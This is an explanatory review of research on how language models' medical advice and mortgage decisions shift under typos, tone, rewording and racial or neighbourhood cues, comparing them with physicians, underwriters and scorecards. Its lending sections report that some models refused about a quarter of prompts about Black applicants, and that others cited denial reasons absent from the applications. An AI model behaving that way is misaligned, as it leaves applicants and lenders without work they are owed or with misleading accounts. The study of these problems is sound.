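Depending on the model and question set, between 15% and 37% of questions had at least one wording that changed whether the model answered correctly. Both extremes came from MedQA, the harder question set. Choosing a model for stability alone there would have meant choosing a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which was one of the worst models and answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. The least stable model was a biomedical version of Qwen3, which had the highest accuracy, at 72%.

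The researchers had compressed the models to save memory, which caused some of the instability. On the easier question set, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for 7% of rewrites when compressed and 3% at full precision.

### Changes to the question or the instructions

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, a pathology study by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), is the clearest example of answers changing while accuracy stays the same. It tested four models (SlideChat, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and a text-only version of Qwen3) on multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8 to 23% of the answers but did not detectably change any model's accuracy. Paraphrasing them and adding a new framing sentence changed 25% of the answers. The paper doesn't report how often answers changed when the same question was asked twice in identical words, so an unknown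 share of these changes could be due to chance.

SlideChat was the most stable of the four models under rewording, but this did not indicate that it was using the slides. In a separate test, it answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it.

The wording of the instructions that a hospital or software company adds to each patient's case can also matter. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B on six invented emergencies, using 21 versions of the instructions that varied features such as politeness, punctuation and urgency. For all three models, the recommended actions changed more than the diagnoses did. By the last stage of each case, the top recommended action differed from the one given under neutral instructions 25% to 58% of the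 time.

These large numbers overstate the problem. They include rerun noise, since Harada used a temperature of 0.2 and did not subtract a baseline. Some versions also changed how much risk the model should tolerate, which is a legitimate reason for its answer to change. And a patient in shock may need oxygen and antibiotics at once, so two different top choices can both be reasonable, and Harada makes no claim about clinical errors. Still, the result fits the MIT finding that wording affects decisions about care, and it suggests that testing diagnosis alone will miss part of the problem.

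### Heavier noise

The MIT typos changed 3% of characters. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made much larger changes in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They added typos at levels of 10, 30 and 50%, replaced up to 30% of words with similar-sounding ones, and deleted up to half of the words. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older and much smaller medical language model. The models had to judge the sentiment of tweets, sort medical abstracts by disease, and answer questions about a medical note.

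The results were better than the researchers expected. In 56% of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. It fell by between 5% and 50% in another 39%, and by more than 50% in the remaining 6%. Deleting words lowered performance the most, but deletion removes facts, so we shouldn't count that as a failure to ignore irrelevant wording.

These scores are averages over many texts, so they can't show how many individual answers changed. An improved score can also be misleading. In one example from the paper, a model sorted an abstract about gallbladder cancer under tumours, but the answer key had it under digestive diseases. When misspellings garbled words such as "cancer", the model lost relevant information and switched to digestive diseases, which matched the answer key.

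### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions from MedQA with "None of the other answers". This can look like another rewording experiment, but it changes the correct answer. A clinician confirmed that the new option was the right choice for 68 questions. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about how much each of them lost.

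This test keeps the patient's facts the same but changes the meaning of the question as a whole, because it removes the correct option and makes a different one correct. A model that gave the same answer as before would be wrong. In that respect, the test resembles a positive control.

The study tested whether models work through a case or recognise a familiar answer. A model that reached "reassurance" by reasoning should notice that this option is missing and reject the others. The large drops suggest that the models relied partly on recognition. But ruling out every listed option is also harder than picking the best one, and doctors might lose some marks too. The study did not test doctors, so it can't separate the two explanations. It also provides little evidence about whether a typo would change the advice a patient receives.

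### Labels for who the patient is

Other experiments keep the symptoms the same and change the description of the patient. The largest, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an account from the team's medical school, Mount Sinai, the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. They repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labeled high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those labeled low-income.

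Other labels led the models to recommend more care. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were more likely to send patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. Unneeded care is also harmful, particularly when a patient with a broken wrist is sent for an invasive procedure or psychiatric assessment they didn't ask for.

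This design measures group disparity directly, because it compares the same case under different labels. The main difficulty is that some labels are relevant to treatment. A homeless patient can't easily rest at home or come back for a check-up, so a doctor might reasonably treat them more urgently. Income may determine which scan a patient can afford, but it doesn't affect whether they need one. Differences by income, race or sexual orientation are therefore stronger evidence of bias than differences by housing.

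The labels also make a trait explicit, whereas the MIT experiment mostly changed how the patient wrote, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases. The disparity persisted, with no improvement over GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures.

### From a changed answer to a harmed patient

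If researchers change only the wording of a patient's message, and the model's advice changes more often than when they rerun the original message, the new wording must have caused the extra changes. Few studies of medical advice can establish a cause so firmly. But the conclusion applies only to the models and cases tested, and most of those models were small or are now out of date.

The design can't show how often patients are harmed. For typos, a rough estimate would need four numbers:

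harm rate = (share of messages with typos) × (extra wrong advice when there are typos) × (share of patients who act on it) × (share of those who are harmed)

The MIT experiment measured how typos affect the models' advice, but not how often patients make them. On the question of managing at home, typos added 1.8 cases of wrongly reduced care per 100 messages. Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typos. If the same share of patient messages do, typos would cause about 25 extra cases of wrongly reduced care per 10,000 messages. That is probably too high for these models, because the experiment put an error at about one character in 33, and most real messages with typos have fewer. People may also write to a chatbot differently from how they type a search.

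The last two numbers depend on what happens after the model answers. A nurse may catch the mistake, or the patient may ignore the advice and go to the doctor anyway. If the symptom was minor, waiting does no harm. Rewording experiments don't measure any of this, so a flip rate of 7% could mean many injured patients or almost none.

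## Whether doctors and loan officers are steadier

The argument assumes that competent doctors and loan officers ignore irrelevant wording. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026), Gourabathina and colleagues gave physicians and language models the same reworded cases and compared their answers.

### Ten physicians and five models

The benchmark contains 1,954 cases in 6,232 versions. The cases are Reddit posts, cancer patients' messages and two sets of exam-style vignettes (short written patient cases). GPT-4o swapped or removed the patient's gender in all four sets. It also wrote colourful and uncertain versions of the Reddit posts and cancer messages, and was told to add at most one or two words, such as "really" or "maybe", to a sentence.

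Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, read 2,454 of these versions and answered the three triage questions, which gave 7,356 sets of answers. Three physicians read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer to the original version was the answer key for all versions.

The five models date from 2024 and 2025. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the answer key 91.7% of the time and the average physician 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and also lowered the physicians' accuracy. The table's first three columns of figures cover the Reddit posts. The last column averages all four kinds of rewording and covers only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

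| | Original posts (% correct) | Colourful posts (% correct) | Change (points) | Change where physicians' majority held (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.1 | −5.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 79.8 | −10.1 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1 | 80.8 | −5.3 | −3.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5 | 64.2 | −5.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8 | 71.4 | −14.4 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2 | 61.2 | −12.0 | −14.2 |

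On the Reddit posts, Llama and MedGemma lost about as much accuracy as the physicians did, while GPT-4o lost twice as much and Qwen nearly three times as much. MedGemma's steadiness is worth little, because it was right only 74% of the time on the original cases. A program that gave the most common answer to every case would have scored about 84 to 86%, and rewording the cases would not have changed its answers.

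DeepSeek's results look odd. On whether the patient should come in for a visit, its accuracy fell from 83% to between 59% and 62% under all four kinds of rewording. It would be surprising if removing a patient's gender had almost exactly the same effect as making the patient sound uncertain. The cause may be something that the rewritten versions had in common, such as GPT-4o's habits as a writer, or a difference in how the researchers ran the model. They could have checked the first possibility by having GPT-4o rewrite the cases without changing tone or gender. Without that check, DeepSeek's 14.2-point loss is weak evidence about either. (The paper's summary table puts its average loss on visits at 12.5 points, but the detailed results give 22.5, and only that figure is consistent with the 14.2.)

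### How the answer key affects the comparison

The physicians' five-point fall probably exaggerates how much tone affected them. Each physician's vote on the original posts helped set the answer key, so at least two of the three always counted as right. The physicians who read the colourful version had to match an answer that other people had chosen.

If every physician gave the usual answer to a case 90% of the time, whatever the wording, the three who voted on the answer key would match it 91% of the time on average, but a new physician would match it only 88% of the time. Physicians' measured accuracy would therefore fall by three points even if tone had no effect. This would not lower the models' accuracy, because their answers were not used to set the key.

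The researchers were also concerned that a rewrite might accidentally change the facts, so they repeated the analysis using only cases on which the physicians' majority gave the same answer to both versions. The physicians' accuracy then changed by 0.8 points, GPT-4o's by 3.6 and DeepSeek's by 14.2.

This comparison favours the physicians because it leaves out every case on which their majority answer changed. Their results can therefore vary only in how often one physician disagrees with the other two. If the researchers had instead kept only the cases on which GPT-4o's answer stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy would not have changed.

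This filter removed between 9% and 27% of the cases, depending on the question and the rewording, which means the physicians' majority answer changed that often. Some of those changes must be ordinary disagreement, since different physicians read each version. To measure that disagreement, the researchers would have needed a second panel to read the original text, just as measuring a model's rerun noise requires running it again on the same input. A formal test of whether a model is no worse than doctors would need the same measurement.

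The filtered results are still good evidence about the models. On these cases, two panels of physicians reached the same verdict, yet the models often changed theirs. When patients sounded uncertain, GPT-4o's accuracy on visits fell from 96.0% to 86.6%. Those changes are hard to excuse on the grounds that the cases were borderline. But the filter also reduced GPT-4o's average accuracy loss under colourful language from 10.1 points to 5.4. About half of the original loss came from cases on which the physicians' majority had also changed its answer.

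Changes of gender had less effect on GPT-4o, which lost one to two points on the filtered cases. MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate about visits for women than for men on the original cases, but this gap is more likely due to differences between the patients' illnesses than to a response to the word "female". After the researchers swapped the patients' stated genders, MedGemma was still 5.5 points less accurate on the cases that had originally described women.

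The physicians could only read the text and answer yes or no. In a real consultation, a doctor who is unsure whether "really tired" means exhaustion or is just emphasis can ask the patient. So doctors may be steadier in practice than this experiment suggests, and a chatbot that asks good follow-up questions might be too.

### Too much care or too little

The 2025 MIT study found that rewording led models to recommend fewer visits. Gourabathina and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in 2026. They found that most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that rewording often made this worse.

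The newer study also contains examples of the older problem. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When the message sounded more uncertain, all five models began to recommend a test or referral, which the physicians thought unnecessary. Another patient, who was having cancer treatment, had had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week. In the uncertain version, the patient reported "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or any tests, but the physicians wanted both.

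The MIT study measured how often advice changed compared with reruns, while the 2026 study used physicians' answers to measure how often models recommended unnecessary care or missed needed care. A model can recommend too much care overall and still recommend slightly less after a rewording. The 2026 study also used different models and more cautious rewrites, and it didn't test typos or extra spaces.

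How the researchers asked for an answer may matter as much. In the MIT study, the models replied in free text. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked the same four models for a plain yes or no. The models then told almost nobody to manage at home and recommended tests or referrals for nearly everyone. In a side experiment at temperature 0, asking the three triage questions together instead of one at a time changed 11% to 21% of the answers. It would be unwise to generalise from either study about whether rewording leads to too much care or too little, since the layout of the questions alone can change so many answers.

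### Medical students and machine-written summaries

MedPerturb, the dataset from that 2025 paper, contains 800 versions of 200 cases. Each version was read by three people from a group of 36 American medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. The students agreed with one another only modestly. The researchers concluded that changes to gender and style affected the models more than the students, while machine-written summaries and dialogues affected the students more.

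The first conclusion depends on a statistic called mutual information, which measures how well the decision on the original text predicts the decision on the reworded text:

I = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here *a* is the original decision, *b* is the decision after rewording, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. MedPerturb treats a high value as a sign of stability, but mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. Someone who says yes to half the cases and changes one decision in ten scores about 0.53 bits, while a model that says yes to 2% of cases and never changes a decision scores only 0.14 bits. Since the models in MedPerturb gave nearly the same answer to everyone, their low scores don't show that they were unstable.

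Other results suggest that the students reacted strongly to tone, despite their medical training. The students' majority and the models' majority agreed on whether the patient should manage at home in only 38% of the original cancer cases, but in 94% of those rewritten in colourful language. The models were already telling almost nobody to stay at home, so most of the change must have come from the students becoming much less willing to recommend it. There were only 50 colourful cases, and a small model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote them under instructions to add exclamations such as "wow".

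To create the dialogues and summaries, one copy of GPT-4 played a doctor and another played a patient who answered only what the doctor asked. GPT-4 then summarized the patient's answers. The students changed their recommendations about 20 percentage points more often than the models did. After reading a summary, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often than after reading the original case.

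These changes don't necessarily preserve meaning, because they dropped any fact the AI doctor failed to ask about. A student who saw fewer worrying symptoms had good reason to recommend less care. The models' steadiness may be a fault for the same reason, as it would be if they failed a positive control. The result matters for hospitals because they most often use generative AI to write up notes. A summary that leaves out a symptom can mislead a doctor who would have handled the original record correctly.

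### Framing, noise and mood

Older experiments provide clearer evidence that wording can change a doctor's choice. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the researchers described the results as chances of living rather than chances of dying. The facts were identical, because a 90% chance of living is a 10% chance of dying.

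*Puzzle*, a short retelling for students of statistics, says that 84% of the doctors chose surgery under the first wording and 50% under the second. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 34 in every 100 doctors would have chosen differently had they read the other version. This effect is larger than most effects of rewording on models. But the figures are second-hand, and the doctors were imagining themselves as the patients. The effect may also be specific to this kind of choice, since *Numbers do not add up* reports that framing works differently for drug ratings and preventive behaviour. The comparison also covers only two ways of stating a risk, so it provides little evidence about how doctors respond to typos.

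People can also disagree when they read the same words. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise". In a 2015 study that Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* describes, 48 underwriters at a large insurance company priced the same set of cases. The measure of disagreement was the difference between two underwriters' prices divided by their average. For premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, the difference is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, so the result is 55%.

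strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives a median difference of 55% between underwriters and 43% between the staff who decide how much to pay on claims. The median guess among 828 executives asked how much expert judgements would vary was 10%. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman adds that individuals are also inconsistent with themselves.

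A noise audit compares different people's judgments of the same text, so it is more like giving one application to 48 different models than rewording it for one model. To the customer, though, the choice of underwriter is as irrelevant as a typo. Differences between people also make mistakes easier to notice. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a customer who accidentally sent one application to two offices of a financial firm, got very different quotes and went to a competitor. If both offices had used the same model, the quotes would probably have matched, and the customer would have had no reason to suspect that either was wrong.

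Loan officers are also sensitive to things unrelated to the application. *Clouded Judgment* (Cortés, Duchin and Sosyura, 2016) compared mortgage and other credit decisions with the weather in more than 2,000 American counties from 1998 to 2010. Sunshine tends to improve people's mood. Approval rates were 0.52 percentage points higher on perfectly sunny days and 1.13 points lower on overcast ones than the average for the same county in the same month.

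The difference between a sunny day and an overcast one is therefore about 1.7 points, so the weather changed at least that share of decisions. This is small compared with GPT-4o's 10-point loss, but it comes from real loans, while the model results come from experiments with no reviewer.

Cortés and colleagues also found that borrowers approved on sunny days defaulted more often. The weather had no effect on decisions about applicants earning more than $100,000, whose cases were usually clear, or on interest rates, which computers set. The effect was up to 50% smaller at large national lenders, where decisions were more standardised.

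Loan officers who review a computer's advice have the same weaknesses. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company where an AI system recommends loan terms and an officer makes the final decision after interviewing the applicant. Among loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, although the median effect was close to zero. The officers did worse at busy times and in the half hour before dinner. They did better when they used information that the system lacked, such as an explanation for a lawsuit.

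### The scorecard as the comparator in lending

None of these studies tested whether loan officers react to typos or tone. For many lenders, that comparison would be the wrong one anyway, because a language model would replace a scorecard and not a person's reading of the application. A scorecard gives points for a fixed list of facts, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, then adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off:

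approve if w₁(x₁) + w₂(x₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ) ≥ c

Each x is one field on the application, each w converts that field into points, and c is the cut-off. Two applications with the same values in every field get the same total. Spelling mistakes or a desperate tone in a covering letter don't change the score, because the letter isn't one of the fields.

A scorecard can still be inaccurate or unfair, but spelling and tone have no route into the decision unless the lender adds one.

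A language model can add that route in several ways. If it only copies the income from a payslip into the scorecard, wording can only make it copy the wrong number, which a clerk can check against the payslip. If it summarises the application for an underwriter, what it includes can affect the underwriter's judgement. If it reads the whole file and recommends a decision, every word in the file can affect the result. The Chinese lender's system standardises what applicants submit and relies on more conventional machine learning, but Chen and colleagues report that it also uses language models where applicable. A lender can therefore introduce this sensitivity while the rest of its process looks like ordinary credit scoring.

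Lenders have good reason to read the text. *Making Sense of Soft Information* found that loans went bad less often when loan officers at a credit union had recorded more soft information, meaning details about borrowers that don't fit into standard fields. A borrower who missed payments during an illness and has since recovered may be a better risk than others with the same credit score. But the useful information is the illness and recovery, which the borrower could describe in clumsy or polished English.

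Whether a given flip rate is an improvement therefore depends on what the model replaces. If typos change 1% of a model's decisions, a lender whose officers disagree about far more than 1% of applications might become more consistent by switching to the model. A lender that already uses a scorecard would be introducing a kind of error that its old system could not produce.

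## Mortgage audits that change only race or neighbourhood

A loan file given to a language model includes the applicant's name and address, which both carry information about race. Researchers test whether that information affects the model's decision by running matched-pair audits, which compare two versions of an application that differ only in the applicant's race, name or neighbourhood.

The method comes from studies of hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and randomly gave each one a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names got one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with African-American-sounding names got one for about every 15, according to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*. Because the names were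 random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap. But an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so the researchers could only compare averages. A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so an auditor can submit both versions of an application and see whether the decision changes.

### Race can carry information about risk

Unlike a typo, an applicant's race can help predict whether they will repay a loan. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that minority applicants in the United States tend to have lower credit scores and higher leverage than White applicants. Observable risk factors like these explained most of the racial gap in real lenders' refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. A model that isn't given an applicant's credit score could therefore predict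 repayment slightly better by estimating the score from race or neighbourhood.

Fair-lending law forbids lenders from treating applicants differently by race, even if using race would make their predictions more accurate. Race is therefore irrelevant to a loan decision by law, unlike a typo, which is irrelevant because it carries no information. Audit results also depend on what else is in the file, since a model can use neighbourhood as a proxy for a credit history it doesn't have.

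### Counting the pairs that differ

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. One version of each had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. The reported approval rates imply these counts:

| | Approved with Black name | Denied with Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with White name | 397 | 12 |
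| Denied with White name | 10 | 1,081 |

In 1,478 pairs the name made no difference. The other 22 are discordant pairs, in which the decision flipped, and McNemar's test uses only these. If names have no systematic effect, a discordant pair is as likely to favour the White name as the Black one, like a coin toss. With *b* pairs that favour one group and *c* that favour the other, the test statistic is

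χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic here is (12 − 10)² / 22, or 0.18. If names had no systematic effect, it would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 0.18 is no evidence of a disparity.

The formula is an approximation, and with few discordant pairs it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly. Fair coins would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 10 about 83% of the time, which is the p-value Tripathy and Buckmann report. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this exact version too cautious and recommend a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives 0.68 here.

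McNemar's test can detect a disparity between groups, but it doesn't measure how often individual decisions change. If 300 decisions flipped in each direction, the statistic would be zero, so auditors should also report the flip rate, which was 1.5% for Gemma. A non-significant result doesn't prove equal treatment, but with 1,500 pairs the 95% confidence interval for Gemma's gap is fairly narrow, from about 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black names to 0.7 in favour of White ones.

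### Race stated in the application

The best-known audit of this kind, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), found large gaps between applicants labelled Black and those labelled white. The researchers took 1,000 real applications from 2022 from the public records that American lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Those records leave out credit scores, so the researchers made three versions of each application, with scores of 640, 715 and 790. They labelled the applicant in each version once as Black and once as white, which made 6,000 prompts. Each prompt asked whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to offer, in half-point steps from 3% to 10%. The results here come from the August 2025 revision, but all the models date from 2023 and 2024.

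When the label was "Black", GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often and interest rates 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher. As a positive control, raising the credit score by 61 points increased the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points. The label "Black" therefore lowered the approval rate about as much as losing 120 points of credit score. The gaps were wider for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 47 basis points, which adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years on an average loan.

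All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher rates for Black applicants, by 7 to 47 basis points. The racial gap in approvals varied much more across models, from none for GPT-4 to 32 percentage points for the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta's Llama 3 70B approved 99% of applicants of both races but recommended rates 24 basis points higher for Black applicants, which an audit of approvals alone would not have detected. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to nearly all prompts about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants, even after as many as ten attempts, which could have left a lender without a recommendation for a quarter of its Black applicants. It often declined on the grounds that race should not be a factor.

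Lenders are unlikely to put an applicant's race in the prompt, so tests that use proxies for race are more realistic. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with a distinctively Black or white name, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and its interest-rate gap to 10 basis points. When they named the city in each state with the highest or lowest share of Black residents, the approval gap was 0.3 points, which could be chance, and the rate gap was 6 basis points. The approval gap for names is similar to the unexplained gap of 1 to 2 points among real lenders, though the two studies measured it very differently.

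Audit results may change over time even when the model version is fixed. When Bowen and colleagues repeated the main experiment in July 2024, three months after the first run, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points. This increase is too large to attribute to sampling error, and they suggest that something in the underlying model may have changed.

To check whether the higher rates could reflect real risk, the researchers matched 1,000 approved loans to records of borrowers' actual credit scores and later payments. Without information about race, GPT-4 Turbo's rates for Black and white borrowers with similar finances differed by about 5 basis points, which could be chance, compared with 43 when race was disclosed. Bowen and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often the two groups fell behind on payments, and concluded that the model's gap probably wouldn't maximise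 profit. But about 10% of borrowers fell behind, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups was about 8 percentage points either way, so a substantial difference in either direction could have gone undetected.

### Telling the model to be fair

Bowen and colleagues then tried adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. They also tested a more legalistic instruction to comply with fair-lending law. Both narrowed the gaps, but in very different ways:

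| Effect on GPT-4 Turbo | "No bias" instruction | Legal instruction |
|---|---|---|
| White approvals (points) | +0.2 | −4.2 |
| Black approvals (points) | +8.8 | +1.9 |
| Remaining approval gap (points) | about 0 | 2.4 |
| White interest rates (basis points) | −11 | +18 |
| Black interest rates (basis points) | −32 | +8 |
| Remaining rate gap (basis points) | 14 | 25 |

The "no bias" instruction removed the approval gap by increasing approvals of Black applicants. The legal instruction narrowed the gap mostly by reducing approvals of white applicants, and it raised interest rates for everybody. An audit that reported only the gap would make both instructions look like improvements.

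### Neighbourhood in place of race

Agarwal and colleagues used applications that never mentioned the applicant's race. Each one came from a census tract (a small area used for statistics) that was at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. The researchers made a second version of each application by replacing the tract's details with those of a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% White. They tested both versions of all 8,373 applications on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

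Under the basic instructions, the largest gap was for applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of them, but only 34.0% of the same applications with a White neighbourhood. The gap of 20.6 points means the decision changed in at least 77 of the 373 pairs. Even if as many decisions as possible had changed in the opposite direction, McNemar's statistic would be about 18, far above the significance threshold of 3.84.

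That is the worst case in the study. The same model's gap averaged 12.0 points over the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. This average gives a group of 44 pairs as much weight as one of 1,690, and counting every pair equally lowers it to about 10.4. The next table gives the unweighted averages over the combinations for all four models, in percentage points, with and without an anti-bias instruction.

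| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anti-bias instruction | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Be fair and obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap, but giving it the role of a fair-lending examiner widened the gap. No instruction narrowed the gap for all four models. The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood came closest, narrowing it for three models but slightly widening it for Qwen.

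GPT-4 Turbo responded much better to a similar request. It is a far larger model, and Bowen and colleagues put their instruction directly before each question. Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the system message, which holds general instructions, and formatted the whole prompt as a chat, which the models had not trained on. They acknowledge that this may have weakened the instructions' effect, so the failure of their prompts is weak evidence about how a well-configured model would respond.

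### Different reasons for the same refusal

Mistral-7B seems nearly fair judged by its decisions alone. But when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. In New York, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the Hispanic versions and 2.6 for the White versions, and it chose "Other" in 51% of the Hispanic denials and 8% of the White ones. Applicants can do very little with "Other" because it doesn't identify anything to fix or dispute.

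Some of the additional reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model with extra training in finance, cited credit history for 53% of denials in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 46% in the matched White ones, although the prompt contained no credit history. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the loan was the same size relative to the home's value. The real lender had not given most of the reasons the models added, so the models were not simply reproducing the lenders' reasoning.

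Agarwal and colleagues report that anti-bias instructions made the disparity in "Other" worse, which is true of two of the three instructions. They compared 60 combinations of model, state and group. The number in which "Other" was significantly more common for the minority neighbourhood rose from 20 to 35 with the instruction to be fair and to 29 with the examiner role, but fell to 15 with the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood.

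### How far the neighbourhood result carries

The prompt stated the minority share of the tract's population as a percentage, on its own line, so the models didn't have to infer anything from an address. This makes the test closer to Bowen and colleagues' race label than to their city test, in which GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap nearly vanished. The prompt also left out credit scores, savings and employment history, and the researchers point out that a model may therefore give the neighbourhood more weight than it would in a full file.

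A real lender had refused every application in the sample. Such applicants are often near or below the approval threshold, where Bowen and colleagues also found the widest gaps, so the gap among all applicants would probably be smaller. By the lender's standard, "deny" was always the right answer, and the models gave it more often when the neighbourhood was a minority one. Treating identical applicants differently is still unfair, but because of this sample, the study can't show how many creditworthy people would be refused a loan.

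The tract's income could also explain part of the gap. It appeared in the prompt and could differ by up to 10% between the two versions. If the minority tracts were usually slightly poorer, the models may have been reacting partly to income. The researchers could check this by looking only at pairs in which the minority tract was richer. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

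All four models are also small and much weaker than the models a lender could buy in late 2026. The study is good evidence that a neighbourhood's racial make-up can change a language model's decisions and reasons, but we can infer little from it about how large the effect is in systems that lenders use.

### Equal decisions from a model that still tracks race

Gemma's approval rates were nearly identical across names. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, looked inside the model to see whether names still affected its processing. They first compared the scores behind each decision, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer, and also found no meaningful difference.

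A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns the text into a new list of numbers. Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers. At each one, the researchers took the list for the Black-name version of an application, subtracted the list for the White-name version, and averaged the result over all pairs:

μ = (1/N) Σ (h_Black − h_White)

Here *h* is the list of numbers at the point in the text where the model is about to give its decision. The size of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The growth may only reflect larger numbers in later layers, because at both layers where the researchers made the comparison, the difference was about 1% of the size of the full list.

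A difference inside the model might have no effect on its decisions, so the researchers intervened. While the model was processing an application, they added a multiple of the average difference to one layer:

h′ = h + α μ

This technique, called activation steering, pushes the model towards the state it would be in if the applicant had a Black name. The researchers tried it on 32 applications with White names that Gemma had approved, raising the strength of the push, α, to as much as 40. In layers 18 to 24, the strongest pushes turned almost all the approvals into denials. Pushing Black-name applications the other way had much less effect. When the researchers took the difference from a late layer and added it at layer 24, all 32 approvals became denials with α at only 10.

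These results show that Gemma's internal signal of race can change its decisions. They don't show that it does so in normal use, where changing a name amounts to a push of roughly α = 1. Large pushes can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to race. Pushing in the opposite direction had a weak effect, and a placebo test with pairs of names from the same racial group produced fewer flips, which is some evidence that such disruption doesn't explain the results. But the placebo differences were smaller, so the same α gave a weaker push. A random push of equal size would have been a better control.

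The effect also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the asymmetry was reversed, and steering was most effective at flipping decisions for applicants with Black names. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering mostly made the output incoherent. The Gemma result therefore does not show that models in general have a suppressed bias against Black applicants.

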